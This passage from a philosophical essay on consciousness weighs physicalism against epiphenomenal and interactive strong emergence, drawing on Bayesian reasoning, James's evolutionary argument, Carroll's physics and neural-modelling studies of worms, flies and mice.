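*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares two small networks. In the first, each of four units reads the other three, with some random error. In the second, the first unit is set by a coin toss and each later unit copies the one before it, correctly about 70% of the time. In both, the output two steps later matches the input about 57.8% of the time, whatever the starting state. The first network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the second has none. Someone who looked inside could tell the networks apart, but the outputs would not indicate which, if either, had an experience.

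Giulio Tononi, who devised integrated information theory, and Christof Koch accept the consequence in *Consciousness* (2014). A loop-free system that behaved exactly like a human being would, they hold, be a perfect zombie. (Unlike the philosophers' zombie, it would differ physically from a person.)

Kleiner and Hoel generalise the point. If experimenters can vary the internal data that a theory uses while the reports stay the same, then for any report, the theory and the report disagree about some possible system. Either the theory is false or every inference from a report is wrong. If the reports fix the internal data, they can never conflict with the theory, so nothing could refute it. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that a broad class of theories that define experience by function avoids the first problem, because no substitution that changes the internal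 data but not the reports exists for them. Hoel answers in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) that such theories either change their predictions when the shortest equivalent program replaces the original, or make predictions that merely follow the reports.

Another reply, which *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) attributes to Larissa Albantakis, is that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, a check the substituted system would lack. This is a fair point against treating every system's reports alike. But it does not help to choose between the structure-fixed view and epiphenomenal strong emergence, because on both views the healthy adult has the experience and reports it correctly.

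The two sides could agree on a complete list of which brain states go with which experiences. If integrated information theory were correct, a physicalist would treat its formula as an account of what experience is, and a follower of Broad would treat it as the long-sought psychophysical law. Trusting people's reports can help scientists choose between different lists, but it can't settle this dispute because both sides accept the same list.

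### Why the interactive version is different

Interactive strong emergence breaks step 1 of the argument. If the look of red changes what neurons do, the ordinary laws would not predict some of the events in the volunteer's brain, and the record may differ. Kleiner and Hartmann accept that their result does not cover strong emergentist theories with new causes. In *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (2023), Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig call consciousness "dynamically relevant" when it makes a difference to how a physical system changes over time, and they point out that it must be dynamically relevant if it causes closure to fail. O'Connor and Wong's version escapes the argument for the same reason.

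The American philosopher David Lewis, a physicalist, called the interactive view "a worthy opponent, daring to face empirical refutation", in a passage quoted at the start of Koksvik's *In Defence of Interactionism* (2006). He also expected that advances in physical explanation would make the view not credible.

Bayes's rule shows how far an experiment could move opinion. The odds between two hypotheses are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. As an example with invented numbers, suppose physiologists record from neurons while a person is in pain and look for firing that the known laws do not predict. If interactive strong emergence is true, they have a 40% chance of finding an anomaly. If known physics fully accounts for the firing, they still have a 1% chance of an apparent anomaly, because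 of faulty equipment or a mistaken calculation. Someone initially gives the structure-fixed view a probability of 60%, the epiphenomenal version 30% and the interactive version 10%.

| Hypothesis | Before the experiment | If no anomaly appears | If an anomaly appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-fixed view | 60% | 62.5% | 12.2% |
| Epiphenomenal strong emergence | 30% | 31.2% | 6.1% |
| Interactive strong emergence | 10% | 6.3% | 81.6% |

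A null result is 60% likely on the interactive version and 99% likely on the other two, so it multiplies the odds on the interactive version by 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61. A positive result multiplies them by 0.40/0.01, or 40. Any given result is as likely on the structure-fixed view as on the epiphenomenal version, so the likelihood ratio between those two is 1. The structure-fixed view is therefore twice as probable as the epiphenomenal version in every column, and would remain so however many experiments were run.

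A single null result is weak evidence against the interactive version. Ten independent ones would cut its odds to less than 1% of their starting value, but repeated experiments are seldom independent. If the effect is too small for one set of electrodes, ten laboratories using the same electrodes will all miss it. If the theory's effects were so slight that the chance of an anomaly was 2% rather than 40%, a null result would barely lower its odds (by a factor of 0.98/0.99), and a positive one would only double them. A theory can therefore be interactive and still be almost as hard to test as the epiphenomenal version. If faulty equipment produced apparent anomalies 10% of the time rather than 1%, a positive result that would have raised the odds by a factor of 40 would raise them by only a factor of 4.

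A confirmed anomaly would refute the structure-fixed view as defined here, but physicalists could still say that physicists had found a new force or a new power of matter, and that pain was identical with some state involving it. Once scientists had included the new force or power among the laws of nature, the question of whether pain was that state or merely accompanied it would come back, and the argument from records would apply again.

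### Simplicity

When two hypotheses predict the same data, the data don't change the odds between them. In the example, the two-to-one ratio came from the invented starting values, so anyone arguing for the structure-fixed view has to justify such a ratio.

Physicalists usually appeal to simplicity. According to Sober, in *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, identity theorists, who hold that experiences are brain states, argue that physicalism has a long run of success in explaining other things and that their theory is more parsimonious than dualism. The comparison is with vitalism, which no biologist took seriously once the physical basis of living processes was reasonably well understood. Nobody proved that no vital force accompanies digestion without affecting it, but nobody saw any need for one. The epiphenomenal version likewise adds a basic feature of nature and basic laws, but explains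 no physical event that the structure-fixed view leaves unexplained.

An emergentist can reply that vitalists proposed their force to explain what living bodies do, so it became redundant when chemistry explained the same things. The pain of a burn is different because it is one of the things to be explained, not something proposed as an explanation.

Simplicity may not favor physicalism either. A physicalist has to find out by observation that pain is one kind of neural activity and the look of red another, and the list of these findings is as long as the emergentist's list of laws. Lewis mentions Richard Brandt's doubt that identifying experiences with brain states is any more economical than one form of dualism. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), Lewis avoids the objection by not relying on economy. He compares an experience to the unlocked state of a bicycle lock, which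 is the state that results from setting the combination and lets the lock open when someone pulls. If a certain position of the metal parts does this, then that position is the unlocked state, and there is no further state to add. Similarly, if pain is defined by its typical causes and effects, and a neural state has them, then the neural state is pain. This argument doesn't need simplicity, but it works only for someone who accepts that definition of pain, which the strong emergentist denies.

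The structure-fixed view is still slightly simpler. The two lists are equally long, but the physicalist's entries are identities, and nobody needs to explain why a thing is itself, whereas each of the emergentist's entries is a basic law about a very complicated arrangement of cells. How much this should count depends on one's view of the Mary and zombie arguments. If either is sound, the structure-fixed view is false and its simplicity is irrelevant. Someone who thinks they establish nothing has little reason to accept the extra laws.

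### Why harmful things hurt

Simplicity favours the structure-fixed view over the epiphenomenal version whatever experiences are like, but an older argument depends on what particular experiences are like. In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James (1890) observed that pleasures generally go with what benefits an animal and pains with what harms it. Burns, wounds, suffocation and hunger are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. Natural selection can explain this if feelings affect behaviour. An animal that enjoyed suffocating enough to hold its head under water would have "a longevity of four or five minutes". But if feelings do nothing, James saw no reason why burning "might not give thrills of delight" and breathing cause agony. Animals' neurons would still make them pull away from fires and breathe.

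Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, treats this as an inference to the best explanation, based on the general match between benefit and pleasure and between harm and pain. A few exceptions do not matter much. James mentions drunkenness, which many people enjoy although it is harmful, but our ancestors' survival did not generally depend on alcohol.

Epiphenomenalists usually answer that useless traits often evolve as by-products of useful ones. Frank Jackson gave the example of a polar bear's heavy coat. The weight is a nuisance, but it comes with the thickness that keeps the bear warm. In the same way, natural selection could have favoured neural states that make animals avoid injury, and pain could come with those states. This explains how a feeling with no effects could exist, but not why the feeling that accompanies avoidance is unpleasant.

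Klein (2019) argues in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* that James had already considered by-products. James thought that the morbid fear of heights was one, since it varies greatly from person to person and does more harm than good. Life-essential pains, by contrast, are much the same in everyone, come in many kinds, and are finely graded. Passing a gallstone hurts more than having chapped lips, and breaking a leg hurts more than pulling out a hair, roughly in line with the damage. Thirst makes people want water, and a shortage of sodium makes them crave salt. Biologists take this sort of complexity and precision as a sign of selection. They long believed that the pecten, an elaborate structure of blood vessels in birds' eyes, was an adaptation, even before they had a good explanation of its function.

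Klein's evidence is good, but an epiphenomenalist can account for much of it. Natural selection would make the neural states that register damage varied and finely graded. If a single psychophysical law made stronger activity of this kind produce stronger pain, the pain would be finely graded too. The law would still have to pair those states with pain rather than pleasure, and Klein's examples do not explain why it would.

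The more serious difficulty is that other theories may do no better. Joseph Corabi argued in 2014 that interactionists have to assume not only that feelings have effects but that pain in particular causes avoidance. If pain had caused approach and pleasure had caused avoidance, natural selection would have produced animals that behaved as ours do but found food agonising. Physicalists have a similar problem. They hold that pain is identical with a neural state that causes avoidance, but as far as anyone could have known beforehand, it might have turned out to be the neural state that causes approach. Robinson agrees with Corabi on both points, but insists that epiphenomenalists still have to answer James. Karl Popper had made a related argument in *Does the Identity Theory Escape the Fate of Epiphenomenalism*. He objected that although experiences have effects on the identity theory, the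 evolutionary explanation is entirely physical, so the fact that certain brain processes are experiences plays no part in it.

In *Quanta and Qualia*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2016) accepts James's conclusion that consciousness is not an epiphenomenon. But he then asks whether equations in which consciousness affects matter wouldn't work equally well with the labels "pain" and "pleasure" swapped. Kent has no solution to this problem, and he continues to pursue the idea that consciousness affects matter mainly because it might lead to new experiments.

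Two kinds of theory do predict the match. On Lewis's theory, a state that made animals seek out its cause would not count as pain. On the phenomenal powers view, which Mørch describes in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, pain produces avoidance because of how it feels, so a reversed law is impossible. Mørch thinks James's argument supports only this view, not ordinary physicalism or interactionism. The phenomenal powers view could be combined with interactive strong emergence, but most statements of the interactive version do not include it.

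Mørch also considers whether the match between feelings and behavior might be luck. We can't explain such luck the way physicists sometimes explain lucky features of the universe, by saying that nobody would exist to notice if things were otherwise, because creatures with badly matched feelings would be alive and would notice. Mørch estimates that, by chance alone, the feelings would fail to match more than half the time. If a theory on which pain must cause avoidance makes the match nearly certain, then the match at least roughly doubles that theory's odds against the epiphenomenal version.

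The factor could be far larger if there are many independent psychophysical laws. If a single law covered all pains and pleasures, and could equally well have been reversed, the chance of a match would be one in two. If ten kinds of feeling each had a separate law of that sort, the chance that all ten would match would be one in 1,024. Broad expected a separate law for each basic kind of quality. An epiphenomenalist who wants to answer James should hope that Broad was wrong, at least about pain and pleasure.

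## Whether matter in the brain follows the known laws of physics

Interactive strong emergence and O'Connor and Wong's version are false if causal closure holds in the brain. Nobody has tracked every particle in a conscious brain, so the case for closure rests partly on what physicists have learned about matter elsewhere and partly on measurements of living bodies, nerve fibres and networks of neurons.

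### Chemistry and the decline of British emergentism

Quantum mechanics soon undermined Broad's chemical examples. In 1927, two years after Broad wrote about silver chloride, the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to calculate what happens when two hydrogen atoms meet. They found that the atoms have less energy together than apart, and so form a bond. Their calculated bond was only about two thirds as strong as the real one, but later calculations match the measured strength to better than one part in a million. None of these calculations needs a law that applies only to molecules.

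The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that advances of this sort ended British emergentism. As he understood the emergentists, they believed in extra forces that act only when particles form certain arrangements, such as a molecule or a living cell. He thought this idea was coherent but false. Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute his history in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They found nobody in the 1920s to 1940s who treated quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism, and several people who welcomed it. The entomologist W. M. Wheeler listed quantum theory among the signs that scientists were coming to recognise emergence, and Niels Bohr thought biologists had to accept life as a fact that nothing explains. Hilbert and Sartenaer instead blame hostile philosophers, especially the logical empiricists, who wanted a single unified science and disliked Samuel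 Alexander's advice to accept new qualities with "natural piety". They may well be right about the 1930s, but they do not contest McLaughlin's claim that the extra forces do not exist, which matters more for the brain.

The philosopher Robin Hendry thinks that chemistry still contains strong emergence, in the shapes of molecules. Quantum chemists calculate a molecule's possible states from its Hamiltonian, an expression for the total energy of its electrons and nuclei. Isomers are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. Three carbon atoms and four hydrogen atoms, for example, can form propadiene, cyclopropene or propyne, which have different properties. Scerri explains in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* that isomers have identical Hamiltonians, so the Hamiltonian alone does not determine which isomer is present. Chemists usually choose positions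 for the nuclei first and then calculate what the electrons do, which makes it look as if they assume the structure instead of deriving it. Hendry concludes that the structure is strongly emergent and exerts downward causation on the molecule's parts.

Hendry's isomers seem to have the same quantum description but different structures. Seifert (2020), in *The strong emergence of molecular structure*, points out that if this is evidence against deducing structure, it is equally evidence against supervenience. Strong emergentists normally want to keep supervenience, since they hold that the parts, together with a further law, fix the structure.

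A simpler reply is that one Hamiltonian has many solutions, just as a ball can come to rest in any of three valleys in the same landscape. According to Ross McKenzie (2026), in *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science*, isomers correspond to different low points of a single energy landscape. Chemists also don't always have to fix the nuclei beforehand. Lang and colleagues treated nuclei and electrons alike in a calculation for D₃⁺, an ion with three heavy-hydrogen nuclei and two electrons, and obtained the triangle that experimenters observe. D₃⁺ is tiny compared with a protein, and physicists still disagree about how a molecule that could be in a quantum mixture of two shapes ends up with a definite one. Still, the calculation derived a structure from quantum theory, which Hendry had claimed was impossible even in principle. A strong emergentist about consciousness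 therefore cannot cite chemistry as a precedent for matter that breaks its ordinary laws.

### The Core Theory and the energy of brain chemistry

The physicist Sean Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that physicists already know all the basic laws that matter for everyday life, including what happens in the brain. These laws make up the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. Carroll doesn't claim that physics is nearly complete. Dark matter and the interiors of black holes lie outside the Core Theory, but they make no noticeable difference to people.

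His argument depends on quantum field theories indicating where they could fail, which older theories did not do. Newton's law of gravity worked well for planets, but nothing in it indicated whether it would fail for strong gravity (as it does), very weak gravity or fast objects. An effective field theory comes with a limit on the energy that particles exchange when they interact. If the general principles of quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold, the theory should be accurate everywhere below that limit, including in untested situations.

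Collider experiments have confirmed the Core Theory at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while the electrical and chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10² electronvolts. (One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a potential difference of one volt.) According to Carroll's *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the brain would be outside the theory's range only if physicists had overestimated that range by a factor of over a billion.

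Carroll uses a principle called crossing symmetry to argue against the possibility that an undiscovered particle or force matters at the low energies found in the brain. If a new particle could move electrons in the brain, the same interaction would allow colliding electrons and positrons to create that particle, at a rate that depends on the interaction's strength. Colliders would therefore have detected any particle that interacts strongly enough to affect a neuron, unless it is too massive or too rare to matter in the brain.

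If the theory is local, the brain's complexity is no reason to expect new physics there either. Locality means that what a field does at one point depends only on the fields at that point and on how they vary around it. An electron in a brain therefore follows the same equations as an electron in a rock. A human brain contains about 10²⁷ particles. Carroll divides its volume into cubes whose sides are the Compton wavelength of the electron (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres, a natural length scale in particle physics) and finds fewer than one particle for every 100,000 cubes. The brain is nearly empty by the standards of particle physics, and the equations give no reason to expect anything to change there.

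### What a change to the laws would have to specify

A defender of interactive strong emergence has to reject some part of this picture, and Carroll describes several ways to do it. One is to alter the rule that quantum mechanics uses for probabilities. The theory assigns each possible outcome *a* of a measurement a number ψₐ, its amplitude, and the Born rule makes the probability the square of the amplitude's size:

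p(a) = |ψₐ|²

If two outcomes have amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, for instance, their probabilities are 36% and 64%. The altered rule would be

p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ)

where Mₐ stands for something mental about the situation. In a brain that is in pain, the probability of the first outcome might be 37%. Over many molecules, this could speed up or slow down a chemical reaction and so change what a neuron does, while instruments with no experiences would go on obeying the Born rule. A physicist could tell 37% from 36% with about 20,000 repetitions, but they would have to take place in the right kind of brain.

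Another possibility is that the mass or charge of a particle depends on its surroundings, so that electrons are slightly heavier in a conscious cortex. Energy and momentum would then not be conserved, unless some mental store of energy made up the difference. A third possibility is that particles have extra mental states. This conflicts with experiment, because the number of states an electron can have affects how electrons scatter. An electron that could be "happy" or "sad" as well as spin-up or spin-down would scatter at measurably different rates.

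Carroll objects that supporters of these options seldom state them precisely, though he doesn't think the options are incoherent. To make a serious proposal, supporters would have to say what the mental quantity is, how it changes over time, which equation it alters and by how much, and what happens to the conservation laws.

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, write down the general form that such a law could take. Let aᵢ be the state of one small part of a system, such as an electron. Its state a moment later would be

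aᵢ(t + Δt) = own behaviour + effect of neighbours + σ(a) × new effect

The first two terms are ordinary physics. The factor σ(a) is a filter that depends on the state of the whole system. It is zero when a few particles collide in a laboratory and larger when particles form something like a brain. The new effect can also depend on large-scale variables that the state of the particles does not determine. They call this "Type-3" or augmented emergence and regard it as the closest match to strong emergence. Physicists who studied only small systems would not detect the last term and would find no error in their theory.

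In "Type-2" emergence the equation has the same form, with a filter and an extra term, but the extra term depends only on the particles. Carroll and Parola classify it as weak emergence because the particles still determine everything. The usual interactive version of strong emergence seems to belong to this type. If a brain state always brings the same pain with it, an equation for the pain's effect can describe the brain state instead of the pain. O'Connor and Wong's version does belong to Type-3, because earlier experiences can make a difference that the present brain state does not record. If the usual version is true, a large enough set of brain recordings would reveal a regular law with an unexpected term, whereas if O'Connor and Wong's is true, some of the variation would remain unexplained however completely physicists described the brain's present state.

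Carroll's paper also replaces a mental state with a physical one. He argues that if a physical state P always leads to a mental state M, which leads to behaviour B, we can drop M and say that P leads to B, so M might as well have no effect on behaviour. But the law from P to B could still differ from the Core Theory, and experiments could reveal the difference.

Carroll and Parola list several mathematical requirements for any theory of this form: its equations must have well-defined solutions, must not produce runaway growth, and must respect gauge invariance (a symmetry on which the known forces depend) and the conservation laws, or violate them only by amounts too small for existing experiments to have detected. They see no reason within physics to expect such a theory to be true. Adrian Kent has nevertheless written down simplified models in which consciousness alters physical events.

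### Extrapolating from simple systems to brains

Goff replies to Carroll that physicists have confirmed the Core Theory in relatively simple systems and are extrapolating when they apply it to brains. The physicist Don Page has also remarked that people rarely test physics inside conscious beings. In a recorded discussion with Carroll, Goff suggested that strong emergence could add new behaviour without violating the Core Theory. Carroll answers in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* that this is impossible, because the theory makes a definite prediction (or gives definite probabilities) for every particle in the brain, so new behaviour would contradict it. He asks anyone who expects such a violation to show him the equations.

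Carroll is clearly right on the second point, but Goff has a better case on the first than the energy figures suggest. The factor of a billion is evidence against failures of the Core Theory that depend on energy, but an emergentist expects a failure that depends on how matter is organised. Carroll accepts that experiments on a few particles do not necessarily rule out laws that apply only to complicated collections of them. He can object, though, that such laws would violate locality, one of the most basic principles of quantum field theory.

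The disagreement is therefore about how far to trust locality in large, organised systems. There is a good deal of evidence from systems between colliding particles and brains. Solids contain more than 10²² atoms per cubic centimetre, and engineers rely on quantum mechanics to design transistors and lasers. The physicist George Ellis (2020) draws the opposite conclusion from the same materials in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*. In a semiconductor, the regular arrangement of the atoms shapes the motion of the electrons, and the vibrations of the whole lattice behave like particles, called phonons. Ellis argues that physicists cannot derive this from the equations for electrons and nuclei without borrowing higher-level concepts such as the lattice. He quotes the physicist Anthony Leggett, who called most supposed derivations of this kind "bogus".

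Ellis counts a phenomenon as strongly emergent if it can't be explained without borrowed concepts. But the lattice acts on the electrons in silicon through ordinary electrical forces, and describing them requires no new law. Strong emergence in his sense is compatible with the Core Theory, so it doesn't support the claim that felt qualities alter what neurons do. The solids he discusses are fairly good evidence against that claim, since organisation matters enormously in them and the known equations still hold. Goff can reply that a transistor feels nothing, and only measurements on animals can answer that objection.

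### The argument from physiology

The philosopher David Papineau has given the best-known argument from such measurements. In a 2001 article, which *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* summarises, he traced how the evidence for causal closure (he calls it the completeness of physics) built up over several centuries and became overwhelming only in the middle of the twentieth. He thinks this explains why physicalism became the leading view of the mind at about that time. Many earlier scientists had taken special vital or mental forces seriously, and Newton's physics did not exclude them. Then biochemists worked out how enzymes function and what DNA is, and physiologists explained how nerves carry signals, and they found only familiar forces wherever they looked closely.

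This reasoning needs a slightly stronger statement of closure than "Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause." The British philosopher E. J. Lowe described a case in which a brain state produces a feeling at the same instant, and the two together produce the next brain state. By the reasoning that Kim used against the interactive version, the first brain state is then sufficient for what follows, even though the feeling is indispensable. To exclude this case, Papineau requires the sufficient physical cause to be *immediate*, so that it does not work through a feeling. Closure in this form is the premise of Kim's exclusion argument that interactive emergentists reject.

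The meaning of closure also depends on the word "physical". If "physical" means whatever current physics recognises, closure is probably false, because physicists will revise their theories. If it means whatever a perfect future physics will recognise, nobody knows what closure means. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, take "physical" to mean "not irreducibly mental". They then argue by induction that irreducibly mental causes probably do not exist, because long and detailed study of living bodies should have revealed them and has found none. They accept that physiologists have not identified all the causes of bodily movement.

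Failure to find something is evidence against it only if the search could have succeeded. Montero and Papineau give the example of someone who has never seen bats in the cellar but has only been there by day. To the objection that the search for mental causes has been similarly limited, they reply that no other method of investigation has found such causes either. Montero suggested a stricter condition in 2003. We can dismiss ghosts because we also know fairly well what makes the noises at night. By the same standard, we can dismiss mental causes only if we understand well what moves the body.

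Lowe thought that the search could not succeed. In his example, an observer sees one brain state regularly followed by another and takes the first to be the whole cause. Someone who only recorded which event follows which would make this mistake. But if the feeling made a difference, a calculation from forces measured elsewhere would give the wrong result. Lowe's mental causes would therefore be hidden only from observers who made no such calculation, which is a weaker claim than he needed.

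Another criticism is that when physiologists find a gap in their explanation, they look for a further physical cause and never consider a mental one, so they might mistake a real mental cause for a physical one they have not yet found. Physiologists do work this way, but the history of astronomy suggests that the habit need not hide an anomaly for ever. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed, they looked for an unseen planet and did not find one. The discrepancy remained until 1915, when Einstein explained it with a new law of gravity. It survived about sixty years of wrong explanations because the measurements were precise and the prediction was exact. Whether physiologists have comparably precise predictions depends on the case.

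### Energy balance in living bodies

In the nineteenth century, the conservation of energy seemed to settle the question. The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who published the principle in general mathematical form in 1847, thought that a vital force would make perpetual motion possible. According to *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, he reasoned that if a living body could suspend an object's weight for a moment, it could lift the object without using energy and then get useful work from letting it fall.

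Physiologists later tested energy conservation in animals. In the 1890s Max Rubner kept dogs in a calorimeter, a closed chamber that measures heat, and compared the heat they gave off with the energy in the food they had used up. Around 1900 Wilbur Atwater and Francis Benedict did the same with human volunteers, who lived in a small sealed room for days at a time and sometimes pedalled a stationary bicycle. In both cases the totals agreed to within about 1%. The volunteers were awake much of the time, so these results, unlike most of the evidence from physics, come from conscious beings.

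Calorimetry accurate to 1% could still miss an influence large enough to affect neurons. An adult at rest gives off about 100 watts, so an error of 1% is one watt. Opening a single sodium channel, one of the tiny gates that start a nerve impulse, takes very roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so one watt could open about 10¹⁹ channels a second. Even if each of the brain's 86 billion neurons had a million sodium channels, that would open every channel about a hundred times a second. Calorimetry would also miss an influence that moved energy from one part of the brain to another without adding any, because the total would not change. It is therefore only weak evidence against a force that slightly alters the activity of neurons, though it is good evidence against a vital force that powers the muscles.

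Conservation of energy does not logically imply closure either. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* illustrates this with a fighter pilot who shoots down an enemy plane that would have stopped a bomber. The pilot helps to cause the destruction of the bomber's target without transferring any energy to it. Similarly, one non-physical thing might stop another from interfering with a billiard ball. The ball's motion would then have a non-physical cause, even though the ball rolled exactly as physics predicts. This is a sound objection to the claim that conservation laws prove closure. It does not support interactive strong emergence, however, because every physical event in the example is just what physics predicts. Experiments could not detect such an influence, just as they could not detect the epiphenomenal version.

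### The nerve impulse

In 1952 the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a much more exact test, in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction and excitation in nerve*. They worked on the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre up to about a millimetre thick. An electronic circuit held the voltage across the fibre's membrane at a chosen value while they measured the current. By replacing most of the sodium in the surrounding sea water, they could separate the current that sodium ions carry from the current that potassium ions carry. They fitted equations to each, and added them up:

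I = C dV/dt + g_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + g_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + g_L (V − V_L)

Here I is the total current through the membrane and V is the voltage across it. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor. The other terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak. Each g is the maximum conductance for its current, and each voltage with a subscript is the voltage at which that current stops. The quantities m, h and n vary between 0 and 1 and describe how far the sodium and potassium pathways have opened or closed.

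None of the measurements involved a travelling impulse. To predict one, Huxley assumed that it moves along the fibre at a constant speed, guessed the speed, and worked through the equations step by step on a hand-cranked calculator. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage went towards infinity. Only a speed of 18.8 metres per second gave an impulse that rose and then returned to rest. The measured speed was 21.2 metres per second.

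The calculated speed was therefore about 11% too low. An error of this size is not surprising, because fibres differ and the constants came from several of them, but an unknown influence that changed the speed by a tenth could have gone unnoticed. The fibre had also been removed from the squid and presumably felt nothing. The experiment is good evidence that a nerve impulse in isolation is an ordinary electrical event. Researchers have since identified the channels that carry the currents and extended similar equations to many kinds of neuron.

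To infer closure in a conscious brain from results about single neurons, one must assume that neurons act together as one would expect from their separate behaviour. The philosopher David Robb pointed out in 2018 that strong emergentists deny this. They can accept every result about single fibres and synapses, and say that felt qualities make a difference only when many neurons work together. This is the most serious criticism of the argument from physiology, because the best evidence concerns the brain's parts rather than the whole. Answering it requires predictions about networks of neurons.

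### Predicting activity from wiring

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote in 2019 that nobody had a complete model of how its nervous system behaves. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated the worm's neurons with light and recorded how others responded. The responses differed from what the wiring predicted, as a strong emergentist might have expected, but part of the difference had an ordinary explanation. Neurons also release signalling molecules that drift to cells they aren't directly connected to, and some of the responses disappeared in mutant worms that lacked this kind of signalling.

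In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues published *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, which describes a network built from the wiring of the fruit fly's motion-detecting pathways. The wiring map did not include the cells' electrical properties, so they adjusted those until the network could detect motion in video clips. They used no recordings of neurons to do this, but the network's activity agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Also in 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues, in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated more than 125,000 neurons, most of the fly's central brain. Each simulated neuron added up its inputs and fired when the total reached a threshold, and a single adjustable number set the strength of all the connections. When the researchers activated the neurons that taste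 sugar, the model predicted which others would respond and which would drive feeding. About nine in ten of the predictions they checked were correct.

These results are impressive for such simple models and suggest that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does. But most of the predictions were about whether a cell responds or which stimulus it prefers. A neuron could fire at twice the predicted rate and the prediction would still count as correct, so the tests could have missed a large anomaly. It is also unclear whether flies are conscious. Feinberg and Mallatt think that arthropods are, but other scientists doubt it.

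Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, explain why wiring alone is often not enough to predict neural activity. They simulated pairs of networks with the same connections and trained one to reproduce the other's output. The trained network could match the output even though its individual neurons behaved quite differently, because many combinations of cell properties give the same output. Recordings from a small share of the neurons were often enough to remove the ambiguity. So when a wiring-based model fails to predict a neuron's activity, the first explanation to consider is an unmeasured property of the cells.

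Mice are a better test because they are more likely to be conscious. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Eric Wang and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of awake mice watching films. The network used the film and the mouse's eye movements and running speed to make quantitative predictions of the activity of thousands of neurons. It also did well on images unlike those in training, such as moving dots.

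This success is limited evidence for closure because the researchers scored the model mainly on each neuron's average response to repeated showings of the same film, and corrected the score for variation between showings. That is a sensible way to study vision, but it sets aside any influence that differed from one showing to the next. The variation between showings is large. In a 2023 competition to predict mouse visual cortex from film, the winning model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.29 with the activity on single showings, so the model accounted for roughly 8% of the variation. Much of the other 92% is recording noise or the effect of inputs that the model did not have, and these data cannot show whether any of it is an anomaly.

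The other limitation would remain even if the model were perfect, because it learned from awake mice. If the experience of seeing a moving shape altered the firing of neurons in a regular way, the training data included that effect and the model would have learned it. Good predictions from a model trained on conscious animals therefore show that their brains are regular, but not that the regularities follow from the laws that govern unconscious matter.

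### A test with unconscious tissue

The remedy is to fit the model while the animal is unconscious and test it when the animal is awake. Researchers would measure the wiring, channels and synapses of a piece of cortex in the unconscious animal, and adjust a model until it reproduced the activity. They would then wake the animal, give the model the inputs the cortex now receives, and compare its predictions with the recordings. The model would have to consist of physical equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's, since there is no reason to expect a purely statistical model of sleeping cortex to predict the activity of waking cortex.

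If interactive strong emergence is true, the errors should have a pattern. They should appear when experience returns, mainly in cells whose activity goes with a particular experience, and they should grow with its intensity. Noise would not be the main obstacle. An influence that accounted for only 1% of the variation in a neuron's firing would correspond to a correlation of 0.1, which about 800 independent measurements would usually detect. It would be much harder to establish where the errors came from, because many ordinary things also change when an animal wakes up:

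- Brain chemistry. Cells deep in the brain release more acetylcholine and noradrenaline, which make cortical neurons more excitable and alter the strength of their synapses.
- Anaesthetics. Drugs such as propofol act directly on the receptors through which neurons inhibit one another, so a model fitted under anaesthesia describes drugged cells. Natural sleep avoids this but not the change in brain chemistry.
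- Missing inputs. Waking cortex receives signals from the rest of the brain, including signals about movement, and recordings never include all of them.
- Range. Neurons are more active, or active in different patterns, and the equations may be inaccurate in conditions to which nobody fitted them.
- Instruments. Many recordings follow a fluorescent dye or protein that reacts to calcium and not the electrical impulses themselves, and its response can change with the state of the cell.

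These factors would almost certainly produce errors whether or not felt qualities affect the brain. If the chance of seeing errors is 95% when known physics is the whole truth, then finding them could multiply the odds on interactive strong emergence by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Finding errors would be far more informative if the researchers had first measured each of these factors and included it in the model, because ordinary causes would then rarely produce errors.

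A smaller version of the test avoids some of these problems by predicting the firing of one neuron at a time. A typical cortical neuron receives several thousand synapses. If researchers could measure the currents that enter it, and the chemicals around it, in an awake animal, they could calculate when it should fire without modelling the rest of the brain. Inputs could then be missed only through incomplete measurement, and wiring errors elsewhere would not affect the result. Closure implies that the calculation is equally accurate when the animal is awake and in dreamless sleep, within measurement error. The usual interactive version implies that its accuracy differs between the two states for at least some neurons.

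## Mathematical models in which consciousness changes physical events

A few physicists and philosophers have written down the kind of equations that Carroll asked for. None of their models is a developed theory of the brain, and some of the physicists doubt that their own models are true. But the models show that interactive strong emergence can be stated precisely enough to calculate with, and so to work out what evidence would count against it.

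### A law that protects gliders

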